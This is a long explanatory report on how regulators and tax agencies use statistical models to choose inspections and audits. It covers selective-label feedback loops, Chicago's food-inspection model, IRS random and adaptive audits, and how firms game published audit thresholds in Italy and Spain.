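Part of the gap could reflect effort instead of selection. Inspectors knew which cases they had chosen, and neither pay nor promotion rewarded them for working equally hard on the others. But when the researchers gave inspectors data and warning flags for a random set of cases, the evasion they detected didn't increase significantly. The researchers also estimate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Both findings fit their explanation that the inspectors had real expertise that the available data could not replace.

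A study of a different tax in the same country found the opposite. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared ways of valuing property for taxation in Dakar, the capital. An algorithm did better than officials using their own judgment and better than a mixture of the two. The researchers attribute the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. The results probably differ because a building's value depends largely on features that anyone can record, while a firm's evasion depends on what it has kept out of the records.

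### When an override adds information

Boston had years of violations on file for most restaurants, and even ranking restaurants by their average past violations beat the inspectors' rankings. In Senegal, most firms' files were nearly empty, and the inspectors specialized by industry or area and knew their firms.

An inspector who overrides the score adds information when the decision rests on something missing from the data, such as a new owner, a smell at the fence or a tip from a former employee. An override loses information when the inspector replaces a record of many visits with an impression from a few, or counts a fact twice, for example by moving a plant up the list because of last year's violation when the score already includes it.

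An agency can find out which kind of override is more common among its staff. Suppose inspectors drop 20 firms from a list of 100 and add 20 of their own. The agency asks them to record a reason for each change. It then sends someone to ten of the dropped firms, chosen by lottery, because otherwise it would never learn whether the inspectors were right to skip them. If the added firms have a hit rate of 50% and the dropped ones 30%, the inspectors improved the list. If the rates are reversed, they made it worse. Ten visits are too few to separate skill from luck, so the agency would have to pool results from many offices or years.

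The EPA may soon have better evidence. It asked the researchers behind its hazardous-waste model to build one for the Clean Air Act, and they estimate that the new model could almost double the rate at which inspectors detect violations. J-PAL funded a randomized trial of the model in early 2026. The researchers plan to give inspectors access to the scores in stages and compare inspectors who have them with those who don't yet. They will also survey and interview inspectors before and after about their beliefs and strategies.

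This design measures the effect of offering scores to inspectors who remain free to ignore them, which is how most agencies would use a model. In the EPA's hazardous-waste field test, by contrast, inspectors visited the sites the model chose. If the new trial finds a much smaller gain than the estimated doubling, the surveys may show whether inspectors distrusted the scores, never opened them or had better information. The researchers also plan to use satellite data, which could show pollution at both visited and skipped sites.

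### A better list with fewer visits

Choosing better whom to inspect can make up for some lost inspections, but the IRS has lost too many for this to work on large partnerships. It has examined less than 0.1% of their returns for tax year 2023. According to TIGTA, the IRS had expected new funding to raise the rate to 1.0% for tax year 2026, or about 4,700 of a projected 469,800 returns.

Congress gave the IRS $79.4 billion in new funding in 2022 but later cut this to about $26 billion, taking most of the difference from enforcement. The unit that examines partnerships also lost more than a fifth of its staff in 2025. The IRS has not estimated how the two cuts will affect examinations, and its managers say they will have to reconsider their goals.

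The losses extend to the people who build and run the models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, and that the agency had no plan to replace their skills. Some large partnership returns never went through the AI selection program because the IRS lacked the resources to analyze them, so the program could not select those partnerships, whatever their returns contained.

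A list as good as the one in the EPA's field test could make up for losing about 45% of inspections, but examinations of large partnerships fell by about 91% between tax years 2011 and 2023. If 47% of examinations led to no change, the recent rate for all partnerships, the roughly 3,800 examinations for 2011 would have produced about 2,000 adjustments. The IRS made fewer than 335 examinations for 2023, so even a perfect list would have produced fewer than 335 adjustments. The amount of tax recovered could fall less than the number of adjustments if the list identified the partnerships that owed the most and the IRS examined those.

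A better list is worth less when inspectors make fewer visits. In an invented example, the model's first 100 choices have a hit rate of 40%, and the next three hundreds have rates of 36%, 32% and 28%. The staff's choices have a hit rate of 22% throughout. The model's list therefore produces 48 more hits than the staff's over 400 visits, but only 18 more over 100.

| Inspections | Violations found with the model | Violations found by staff | Extra violations | Extra violations per inspection |
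|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 136 | 88 | 48 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 40 | 22 | 18 | 0.18 |

With 100 inspections, the model's gain per inspection is larger, because the agency visits only the model's top choices. But the total gain falls from 48 violations to 18, while the cost of building and maintaining the model stays roughly the same. An agency with a small budget may therefore do better with a simple rule, such as Boston's average of past violations or a count of past injuries at OSHA. Both achieved most of the gain of a more complex model, and neither needs a team of data scientists. The IRS can't easily use such a rule for large partnerships, because it has examined so few that most have no recent result to average.

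## Feedback from training on inspected firms only

Large partnerships are an extreme case of a problem that affects every model trained on past inspections. Researchers call it selective labels, because labels exist only for firms that were chosen for inspection. Once an agency uses a model to choose its inspections, the model's scores also determine which firms supply the next set of labels, which can create a feedback loop.

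### The rate a model learns

Take all the firms that look the same in an agency's records, with the same industry, size and history of violations. The agency needs to know what share of them are breaking the rules. A model can learn only the share among those that inspectors visited. In the notation of probability, where the vertical bar means "given":

- The agency needs P(violation | features).
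- The model learns P(violation | features, inspected).

A weighted average connects the two:

rate among all firms = (share inspected × rate among inspected firms) + (share not inspected × rate among uninspected firms)

Nobody knows the violation rate among uninspected firms. In the EPA's hazardous-waste data, only about 2% of sites had labels from inspections, so the unknown rate gets about 98% of the weight in the average for all sites.

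Suppose 1,000 sites share the same features, and inspectors find severe violations at eight of the 20 they visit. A model trained on these inspections will score all 1,000 sites at about 0.40. That score is right if the other 980 sites also violate at 40%, but if they violate at 10%, the true rate is 10.6% and the score is nearly four times too high. The inspection records are consistent with any true rate from 0.8%, if no other site is in violation, to 98.8%, if every other site is.

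The violation rate that a model learns from inspected firms matches the rate among all firms with the same features if inspectors' choice among those firms is unrelated to which of them are in violation. Choosing firms by lottery ensures this, apart from luck. The condition fails if an inspector acts on a tip that never reaches the database. A back-test can't detect the resulting error because it also uses only inspected firms. More inspections chosen in the same way only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

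Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, find the same structure in tax, environmental and workplace enforcement. A firm's outcome stays hidden until the agency inspects it, so each inspection both enforces the law and gives the agency information. The agency will miss new kinds of violation if it relies only on what it already knows, but too much exploration will waste inspections.

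### How a loop starts

A hypothetical agency inspects metal shops and plastics plants, and 20% of the firms in each group are in violation. Out of habit, it conducts 80 of its 100 inspections at metal shops and 20 at plastics plants.

| | Metal shops | Plastics plants |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections this year | 80 | 20 |
| Violations found | 16 | 4 |
| Next year, if inspections follow the number of violations found | 80 | 20 |
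| Next year, if all inspections go to the group with more violations found | 100 | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, the split stays at 80 to 20 indefinitely, because inspectors find four times as many violations in the group they visit four times as often. The winner-take-all rule moves every inspector to the metal shops after one year, and the agency then learns nothing more about plastics plants. This rule can also pick the group with the lower violation rate. If 10% of metal shops and 30% of plastics plants were in violation, inspectors would find eight violations at metal shops and six at plastics plants in the first year, and would then all be sent to the metal shops.

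Now suppose the agency sets aside 20 inspections a year and uses a lottery to pick ten firms in each group. It can expect two violations in each, which would be its first evidence that the rates are equal. This evidence is weak, because with only ten inspections per group the two counts would match less than a quarter of the time, even though the true rates are equal. After ten years, with 100 random inspections in each group, the agency would know each rate to within about eight percentage points.

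Both rules fail because they count violations without dividing by the number of inspections. An agency that compared hit rates would see that the rate is 20% in each group (16 of 80 and 4 of 20). A model like the EPA's in effect compares hit rates, because each of its labels belongs to one inspection.

Chance can still start a feedback loop in such a model. If 20% of plastics plants are in violation, 20 inspections will find two or fewer violators about one time in five. The violation rate then appears to be 10% or less, the agency stops visiting the plants, and the estimate never changes. If chance had instead made the plants look worse than they are, the agency would have sent more inspectors and found its mistake. An agency that follows its model therefore tends to correct scores that are too high and keep scores that are too low.

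### The urn model and its limits

The mathematics of such loops comes from research on police patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represent two areas of a city as red and black balls in an urn. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same color.

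When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. With 80 red and 20 black balls at the start, the long-run share of visits to the red area averages 80% and usually varies by four points either way. With eight red and two black, it still averages 80% but varies by about 12 points. With one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely. The fixed 80 to 20 split in the inspection example is therefore only an average.

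If crime rates differ even slightly between two areas, all the visits end up in the area with the higher rate. Suppose the rates are 10% and 11%. When visits are split evenly, the second area supplies 52% of new balls (0.11 ÷ 0.21). This raises its share of the urn and therefore its share of the next day's visits, and the process repeats.

This is a failure for police who want to patrol in proportion to crime, but an agency that wants its inspections to find as many violations as possible is right to send all its inspectors to the 11% group. The agency then learns nothing about the other group, so it would not notice if the violation rate there rose to 20%.

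The speed of the feedback loop also depends on how often the model is retrained. Suppose an agency starts by splitting its inspections 80 to 20 between two groups of firms, then divides them each year in proportion to the violations found the year before. If the violation rates are 10% in the first group and 11% in the second, the second group would take 15 years to receive as many inspections as the first. A policing model retrained daily on patrol data can go through 15 rounds in about two weeks.

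Several assumptions of the urn model don't apply to firms. The urn holds only a count for each area, while a model of firms uses many features, so labels from inspected firms also affect the scores of similar firms that nobody has inspected. Some agencies must also inspect some firms whatever their scores, which provides labels for firms that a model would skip. The EPA, for example, expects inspectors to visit a fifth of large hazardous-waste generators each year.

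Outside reports also reduce this feedback. Police hear of crimes from residents, and agencies receive complaints and injury reports. Ensign and colleagues calculated the effect for policing. Suppose two areas have crime rates of 10% and 30%, and reported and discovered crimes count equally. In proportion to its crime rate, the first area should get 25% of the visits, but by their formula it gets 18%. With discovered crimes alone, it would end up with none.

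But complaints have biases of their own. Chicago left complaint inspections out of the data for its restaurant model, and researchers elsewhere have found that people report food poisoning more readily after eating at Asian restaurants than at American ones.

The evidence for runaway loops comes from mathematics and simulation. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on past crime records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. When they paired the two busiest areas, the busier one should have received 57% of visits, but in the simulation it ended up receiving all of them. For firms, the closest field evidence is reassuring, since the EPA's model did better in its field test than in its back-test. However, the field test covered one round and used a model trained on inspections that people chose, so it doesn't show how the model would perform after ten years of training on inspections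 it selected.

### Labels that record the inspector

The urn model also assumes that an officer finds crime at its true rate. Chicago's restaurant data show how far inspectors' findings can differ from the true rate. The city's health department inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, most of them twice a year. In 2015 it began using a model to help decide which to visit first.

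Chicago's food inspection model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It is trained to predict whether a visit will find at least one critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, found that the strongest of its 16 inputs described the inspector, not the restaurant. The city had sorted inspectors into six groups named after train lines to protect their identities.

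| Inspector group | Inspections in the training data | Hit rate | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 0.202 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | −1.306 |

By comparison, a critical violation at the previous inspection has a weight of only 0.427. If the model gives a restaurant linked to a brown inspector a 5% chance of a critical violation, it gives a restaurant with an identical record linked to a purple inspector a 48% chance. In a test on two months of inspections in 2014, the model put all 99 restaurants linked to purple inspectors among the first 234 of 1,637 visits. Inspectors had cited 43 of the 99 for a critical violation.

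The gap could mean that purple inspectors are stricter or that they cover worse restaurants. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) looked at restaurants that inspectors from two or more groups had visited, and found that the difference came from the inspectors rather than the restaurants.

Scheduling strict inspectors' visits earlier favors the neighborhoods where they work, because each inspector covers a limited part of the city. Singh and colleagues simulated the model's schedule over 16 periods of 60 days. Under the order that inspectors had followed, critical violations took about equally long to find in every part of Chicago. Under the model's order, inspectors would have found them sooner than average in four of the nine parts and at least ten days later than average in two. Differences by race and income were small.

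The city's estimate that the model would find critical violations about seven days sooner comes from the same kind of simulation. Much of the apparent gain may be an effect of scheduling. Kannan and colleagues say the model's inspector input is the person who last visited the restaurant, but Singh and colleagues say it is the person making the visit. If Singh and colleagues are right, the model's schedule would require the strictest inspectors to make two months of visits in about nine days, which no department could arrange.

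Chicago deployed the model, and Kannan and colleagues looked for an effect in the city's inspection records from 2010 to 2018. They reasoned that if routine inspections were catching problems earlier, inspections that followed complaints should find no more violations than before. Hit rates rose for both kinds of inspection after January 2015. Stricter inspectors or a changing mix of restaurants could explain this, so the records don't show whether the model helped.

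The weather also affects the label. Violations involving food temperature and storage were more common in summer, even among restaurants in the same chain.

Singh and colleagues tried four ways of retraining the model to be fairer, which reduced the geographic differences but did not remove them. Changing how the city used the existing model worked better, either by hiding the inspector's group from the model when it calculated scores or by letting the model reorder each inspector's visits without moving visits between inspectors.

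Chicago's model changes only the order of visits, because the department inspects the restaurants anyway. In an agency that reaches 1% of firms a year, the same flaw would affect which firms get a visit at all. Firms near strict inspectors would score higher, receive more visits and add more violation labels to the training data. The FDA's one-day visits could distort labels similarly, because the agency intends to use their results in later targeting.

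### Random audits at the IRS

An agency can obtain the missing labels by inspecting some firms at random. The largest example is the National Research Program, in which the IRS groups individual tax returns by income, self-employment and tax credits, draws a random sample from each group, and audits each selected return almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to set the weights in DIF. It does not train DIF on its ordinary audits, so DIF's past selections don't affect its future weights.

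The program costs examiners' time and burdens people who have done nothing wrong. For years the IRS audited about 15,000 returns annually for it. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a 2024 audit, shows how far the sample has shrunk:

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | Traditional random sample |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 4,000 traditional, 4,000 with the help of AI models |
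| 2020 | 1,500 | With AI models |
| 2021 | 4,000 | With AI models |

The AI-assisted method draws two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, models group returns by how much an audit might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error, and the IRS then draws at random from each group, so every return has some chance of selection. For the second, of 2,500, the IRS picks returns that are likely to produce a large tax change. Only the first sample can show directly how common errors are among all taxpayers.

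IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples would make the national estimates less certain. The traditional sample included more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and the new one includes fewer than 500 a year. A sample one-fifth the size has a margin of error about 2.2 times as wide. GAO also found that the IRS had adopted the new method without a plan for judging whether it works.

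Even line-by-line random audits are also likely to miss some of the income that the wealthiest taxpayers hide, so a model trained on the audit results would underestimate the risk of the people who hide money best.

### Weighting by the chance of inspection

An agency that knows each firm's chance of inspection can correct for uneven coverage by weighting each inspected firm by 1 divided by that chance. An inspected firm that had a one-in-40 chance counts as 40 firms.

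Suppose 200 firms have high scores and 800 have low scores. The agency inspects 100 of the high scorers at random, so each has a one in two chance of inspection, and finds 50 violations. It inspects 20 of the low scorers at random, so each has a one in 40 chance, and finds two violations.

- The raw hit rate is 52 ÷ 120, or 43%.
- The weighted number of violators is 50 × 2 + 2 × 40 = 180, or 18% of the 1,000 firms.

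The second figure is a fair estimate for all firms, but it is unstable, since one extra violation among the 20 low scorers would raise it from 18% to 22%. The method fails for firms that had no chance of a visit, because they have no labels to weight. It also requires the agency to know each firm's chance of a visit, which it does when it picks firms by lottery but not when inspectors pick them on a hunch.

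The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose for police data is a version of this. If officers go to an area 80% of the time, the system discards 80% of the crimes they discover there. For the metal shops and plastics plants, the rule keeps 20% of 16 violations and 80% of four, which is 3.2 in each group. The agency would then divide its inspections equally, but it would discard most of its data. In simulations of commercial policing software, the correction brought patrols close to the true crime rates, though the results were still noisy. The IRS uses weights of this kind to make its random sample represent all taxpayers.

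### Mixing exploration with enforcement

Bandit methods choose inspections both to find violations and to gather information. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who does not know the machines' payouts must decide when to try a new one and when to keep playing the best one so far.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, some of them at the IRS, tested such methods on the National Research Program's audits for 2006 to 2014. Because the IRS had audited every return in the sample, the researchers could look up what any method would have found. Each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. The results reached the model a year later, roughly as in practice, and every method chose at random for the first two years. The researchers then compared each method's estimate of the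 average adjustment among all taxpayers with the true figure.

The simplest rule, called greedy, always audits the returns with the highest predicted adjustment. A mixed rule does the same but chooses about a tenth of its audits at random. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into bins by predicted adjustment, picks a bin by lottery with better odds for the riskier bins, and then picks a return from that bin at random. Because every return's chance of selection is known, the researchers can weight each audited return by the inverse of that chance.

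| Rule | Tax found over nine years | Average error in the estimate for all taxpayers | Spread of the estimate between runs | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Mixed, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
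| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Greedy selection found the most money, although its lead over the mixed rule and Adaptive Bin Sampling was within the margin of error. So in this test a model that trained mostly on its own choices did not get worse at finding unpaid tax, but its estimate for the whole population was off by 16%. Replacing a tenth of the audits with random ones cut that error by more than half and reduced the money found by about 5%.

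Adaptive Bin Sampling removed nearly all of the average error, but its estimate varied widely from run to run. If the true average adjustment were $1,000, a typical run would be off by about $310. A different setting reduced the spread to 24.5% but yielded $1 million less in tax.

Greedy selection may work less well for an inspection agency than it did in the simulation. The simulated model began with 1,200 random audits and chose from a new random sample of taxpayers each year, so even greedy selection drew on a varied pool. Henderson and colleagues caution that greedy selection might explore too little with a larger population and budget. An agency with records only of firms its inspectors chose would also start with worse data.

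Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating this and related research into its audit selection. The redesigned research program similarly uses two samples, one drawn partly to learn and the other to find large errors. GAO's criticism applies here because the IRS had not set targets that would show whether the two samples together outperform the old random sample.

### Evidence from outside past inspections

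A field test adds labels for high-scoring firms that nobody has visited, where a model's predictions are least certain, but it leaves a gap among low-scoring firms. The EPA's test sent inspectors to the model's top choices and the staff's, so it could not show how many severe violations the model had missed at low-scoring sites. To measure that, an agency has to inspect some low-scoring firms, as the IRS has begun to do with partnership returns that its model rated as free of risk.

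Satellites can record some kinds of harm without an inspection. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, describe a trial in Wisconsin, which restricts manure spreading by large livestock farms in February and March because manure can wash off frozen ground into streams. The researchers trained a model to spot spreading in near-daily satellite images. In early 2023 they sent its detections to the state's environmental agency and, separately, to an advocacy group, whose observers drove about 4,300 miles to check them. The two organizations confirmed detections at similar rates.

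The state agency still found the tool of limited use. The rules did not apply to 82% of the spreading it confirmed, for example because the farm was just under the legal size or had spread its manure shortly before February 1. An image can show that manure is on a field, but whether that is a violation depends on the farm's permit and the date. The satellite data were also selective, because the researchers searched mainly around farms with permits. In nine Wisconsin counties, only 3% of the livestock operations visible from above had a permit.

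Unsupervised scoring, which the IRS uses for corporations and partnerships, avoids the feedback loop because it doesn't use audit results. Without those results, however, it can't distinguish unusual returns from incorrect ones. Feeding audit results back into the models, as TIGTA recommends, would let them make that distinction but would also bring back part of the loop.

TIGTA suggests that a model should stop recommending an issue that examiners repeatedly find unproductive. Examiners would then look at that issue less often, and the IRS could be slow to notice if taxpayers began to abuse it. TIGTA also suggests tracking the issues that examiners add themselves, which would give the IRS some information that doesn't depend on the model's choices.

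Timing also biases the training data. For tax year 2021, the IRS could begin examining individual returns in October 2022 and ran its issue-picking model for the last time in February 2023. By then, results were available only from audits completed within about five months. Audits that find nothing tend to close sooner, so a model updated on those results would predict that most issues need no adjustment.

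### Fewer audits, fewer labels

Staff cuts now threaten the IRS's supply of labels from audits. The number of examination and collection employees fell 36%, from 27,217 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The IRS began about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, and revenue from audits fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026).

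IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audits, the agency may lack the data to train new models reliably, or to retrain existing ones when a new tax law changes how people fill in their returns. With weaker models, the IRS could collect less revenue and audit more taxpayers who owe nothing. GAO published this warning in March 2026 but didn't report a measured decline in any model's performance.

Losing 30% of labels evenly across targeted and random audits would do modest damage, widening a model's margins of error by about 20%. Which audits are cut matters more. Suppose an agency makes 900 targeted audits with a 50% hit rate and 100 random audits with a 15% hit rate, and then has to drop 300. If it cuts both kinds in proportion, it keeps 630 targeted and 70 random audits and finds about 325 violations. If it drops all the random audits and 200 of the targeted ones, it finds 350.

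An agency that drops the random audits therefore finds about 25 more violations in the first year. An agency that must justify its budget by its results has good reason to drop them, but each model it trains afterwards will have no recent inspection results from the firms that model ranks lowest.

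## How firms respond to a targeting rule

An agency that drops its random inspections loses training labels and also changes how likely firms think they are to be inspected. A firm that works out it ranks near the bottom of the list may stop complying. A firm near the top may fix its hazards or look for a way to lower its score without fixing them.

### The deterrence calculation

As in the earlier example of the missing railing, a firm that cares only about money complies when

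chance of inspection × penalty > cost of complying

A firm saves money by complying only if its yearly chance of inspection is higher than the yearly cost of compliance divided by the penalty. If the penalty is $100,000 and complying costs $5,000 a year, that threshold is 5%. A firm whose low score gives it a 1% chance of inspection expects to pay $1,000 a year in penalties if it doesn't comply, so it saves $4,000 a year on average. Its score may be low because it has complied for years, and if it now stops, an inspector is unlikely to find out.

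How an agency spreads its inspections therefore affects how many firms comply. Suppose it oversees 1,000 firms, can make 50 inspections a year and imposes a $100,000 penalty. Complying costs $2,000 a year at half the firms and $10,000 at the other half. Every firm knows its chance of being inspected and complies if that chance is at least 2% in the first group or 10% in the second.

| How the agency uses 50 inspections | Chance of a visit | Firms that comply |
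|---|---|---|
| The same 50 firms every year | 100% for 50 firms, zero for the rest | 50 |
| A lottery among all firms | 5% for every firm | 500 |
| Two lotteries with different odds | 2% for the 500 low-cost firms, 10% for 400 of the high-cost firms | 900 |

The lottery does much better than the fixed list, but it spreads inspections too thinly to deter the high-cost firms. If the agency could make only 15 inspections, an even lottery would give each firm a 1.5% chance of inspection and deter nobody, but ten inspections among the 500 low-cost firms would still keep them all compliant. Some concentration therefore helps deterrence too, as long as the agency knows what compliance costs each firm.

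The table counts firms and does not measure harm. If the 50 firms on the fixed list cause most of the injuries, visiting them every year may prevent more harm than getting 500 safer firms to comply.

A common compromise is to choose most inspections by score and a few by lottery. Researchers who simulated inspections under the Clean Water Act recommend this, partly to keep low-risk facilities "on their toes", according to Stanford University. But a small lottery deters very little. The agency that oversees Harlow Castings, the invented foundry, makes 200 inspections among 4,000 firms. If it reserved 20 of them for a lottery among the 3,820 firms not already on its list, each of those firms would have about a 0.5% chance of a visit. With a $100,000 penalty, the lottery would persuade only firms that could comply for about $500 a year or less. At this scale, the lottery is useful mainly for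 the labels it supplies.

Firms respond to the chance of inspection they believe they face, which may be far from the real one. In Italy in the early 2000s, tax advisers spread the idea that any small firm declaring less than the tax agency expected would automatically be audited, when the actual audit rate was around 4%. Johnson and colleagues found that in OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program, an injury rate just above the main cutoff raised a workplace's chance of a targeted inspection by 31 percentage points, but employers didn't know they were on the list and showed no response.

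Firms that are inspected often seem to respond a little to enforcement. *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (1990), a study of 6,842 manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985, estimated that 10% more enforcement would cut injuries by about 1% at large, frequently inspected firms. It also found that the chance of a penalty and its size had unequal effects, although doubling either one raises the expected penalty by the same amount. During part of the study period, an OSHA policy gave employers a reason to report fewer injuries, so some of the drop may reflect underreporting.

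### Improvement or gaming

A firm can lower its score by becoming safer or by gaming, which means changing the score's inputs without reducing the underlying risk. For each input, an agency can ask whether a firm could change it without reducing that risk.

| Input | A change that lowers the risk | A change that lowers only the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries | Putting a guard on a machine | Leaving injuries off the log |
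| Past violations | Fixing hazards before the next visit | Closing and reopening under a new name |
| Size or output | Making less of a dangerous product | Splitting one company into two, or understating sales |
| Industry | Giving up a dangerous process | Registering under a safer industry's code |
| Ratios on a tax return | Reporting the true figures | Inventing figures that look normal for the trade |
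| Time since the last inspection | None | None |
| Record of other plants in the region | None | None, short of moving |

A firm can't fake the last two inputs, but it can't improve them either, so they give it no reason to become safer. An agency that scored firms only on facts beyond their control would prevent gaming but lose much of the deterrence that a score can provide.

The most thorough way for a firm to shed a bad record is to take on a new identity. If a trucking company with many crashes closes and its owner registers a new company with the same trucks and drivers, a model that links records by registration number will treat the new company as having no crash history. An agency can counter this by also matching owners, addresses and vehicles. It can also inspect every new firm, as the FDA does with drug plants, so that registering again doesn't help a firm avoid inspection.

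A firm can also dispute its record. If a mine agency counts only violations that have survived an appeal, an operator who contests every citation keeps them all out of the score until the cases end, even if the defense is weak. Counting citations immediately would prevent this delay, but it would also raise the scores of operators who later win.

### Under-reported injuries

The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from an OSHA policy of the 1980s. In late 1981, federal inspectors and inspectors in several states began checking a plant's injury records on arrival to decide whether to do a full inspection. The policy favored plants with injury rates below the national average, so an employer could avoid a full inspection by leaving injuries off the log.

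The policy did not apply in every state or industry, so Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, could compare how reported injury rates changed after 1981 where it applied and where it did not. Using four statistical models on 3,059 uninspected plants, they estimated that the policy lowered reported rates by 5% to 14%. At the upper end, a plant with 50 injuries would have reported 43.

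Reported rates could also have fallen because plants became safer to avoid a full inspection. *Reestimating Osha's Effects* (Ruser and Smith, 1991) makes this explanation less likely. Ruser and Smith found no evidence that inspections or the threat of them reduced injuries. They again found signs of under-reporting at uninspected plants covered by the policy, but not at inspected plants. OSHA later dropped the records check, partly because of concerns that firms were under-reporting, according to the Cato Institute (1991), a libertarian think tank.

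The data behind OSHA's later targeting program look more reliable. In their appendix, Johnson and colleagues cite a 2005 comparison of employers' reports with workers' compensation claims, which found differences but no systematic under-reporting. They also cite OSHA's own audits of a random sample of employers, which found little misreporting.

Those OSHA audits covered only about 250 of roughly 130,000 worksites a year, according to Reliable Plant, a trade publication. At that rate, a worksite could expect an audit about once in 520 years. Inspectors did not always interview workers, and they came about two years after the injuries. Comparing an employer's report with its own log can reveal a false summary but not an injury that nobody recorded.

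Johnson and colleagues also tested whether employers underreported injuries to stay off the list. They looked for a cluster of workplaces reporting injury rates just below OSHA's cutoffs and found none. But employers would have had trouble aiming just below a cutoff, because OSHA changed the cutoffs in most years and applied them to injury rates from two years earlier. The test would also miss employers who left out injuries without aiming for a particular rate.

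### Italy's published threshold

Most tax agencies hide the rule they use to choose audits, but Italy made one public in 1998 with the sector studies, a scheme for the self-employed and for firms with sales of up to about €5.2 million. Each year these firms report facts such as their staff, costs and floor space, which a statistical model fitted to past declarations in the same trade converts into "presumed revenue". Firms can use free software to see their figure before they file. A firm that declares at least that much is exempt from audits under the scheme, but can still be audited for other reasons.

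The rule gives firms an incentive to declare exactly the presumed amount. Suppose the model estimates a workshop's revenue at €200,000 and its true revenue is €260,000. The owner can declare €200,000 and hide €60,000 with little risk. A workshop that really took in only €190,000 must either risk an audit or declare €10,000 it never earned.

Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, studied about 23,000 manufacturers for tax year 2005 and found a large spike of declarations at the threshold. Firms that kept full accounts, which had partial legal protection from these audits, declared about 3% less relative to their thresholds than other firms. That gap disappeared when the sample also included firms slightly above the threshold. Santoro and Fiorio present their results as descriptive, not causal.

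Better evidence comes from 2006, when the government changed the law to abolish the protection for firms with full accounts. *Do Small Businesses Respond to a Change in Tax Audit Rules* (Santoro, 2017) followed 71,000 small businesses from 2005 to 2008 and found that reported profits and sales rose among those most likely to see the change as raising their chance of audit.

Firms also report the model's inputs, which gives them a second way to game the scheme. Suppose the formula for a trade counts €60,000 for each worker and €100 for each square meter. A shop with three workers and 200 square meters has presumed revenue of €200,000. If it leaves out one worker, its presumed revenue drops to €140,000, and it can safely declare €60,000 less. The agency could audit inputs separately, but Santoro and Fiorio report that it rarely did so before 2006. They did not measure how often firms misreported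 inputs.

Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, had access to more than 26 million tax files from 2007 to 2016. They found nearly ten times as many firms at the threshold, or up to one percentage point above it, as they would have expected without the audit exemption. The cluster was larger in places with more signs of tax evasion. The software reveals the threshold only after the business year has ended, so firms were probably adjusting their paperwork instead of their sales.

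Di Gregorio and colleagues argue for disclosure, though the evidence so far seems to favor secrecy. Starting in 2011, the government protected firms from more kinds of audit if they declared enough, and promised closer attention to those that didn't. It introduced the change one group of trades at a time, so the researchers could compare trades that had it with those that did not yet.

Firms below the threshold declared more, moving toward it, while those above it, now safer from inspection, declared less than they otherwise would have. The increases outweighed the decreases, and over six years reported revenue rose by about 12% and reported gross profit by 16.2% in the trades with the new rules.

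This result shows that a bigger reward for reaching a published threshold raised declarations. It doesn't directly compare a published threshold with a secret one, because Italy's threshold was public before and after the reform. Di Gregorio and colleagues make that comparison with a theoretical model in which firms facing a secret rule all assume the same chance of audit. Real firms may have a fair idea of what attracts auditors' attention even when the rule is secret. The Italian firms were also small businesses, many of which hid a good deal of income. Publishing the threshold might achieve less where most firms already report accurately.

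### Spain's size threshold

In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue a year, and it has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax agency. Reported revenue therefore works like a risk score with a single input, which the firm supplies. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) examined the accounts of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They found more firms just below €6 million than expected and estimated that firms near the threshold had cut their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%. Among the firms that responded, the estimated cut was between €276,000 and €520,000.

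A firm could get below the line honestly by selling less. To test whether firms did this, the researchers compared reported spending on materials and wages, as shares of revenue, on either side of the line. If productive firms had held back output to stay small, both shares would have been lower just below the line, because those firms would have needed less of both relative to their revenue. The wage share was lower, but the materials share was higher. Firms that hide sales and wages and overstate purchases would produce this pattern, although the researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove cause and effect.

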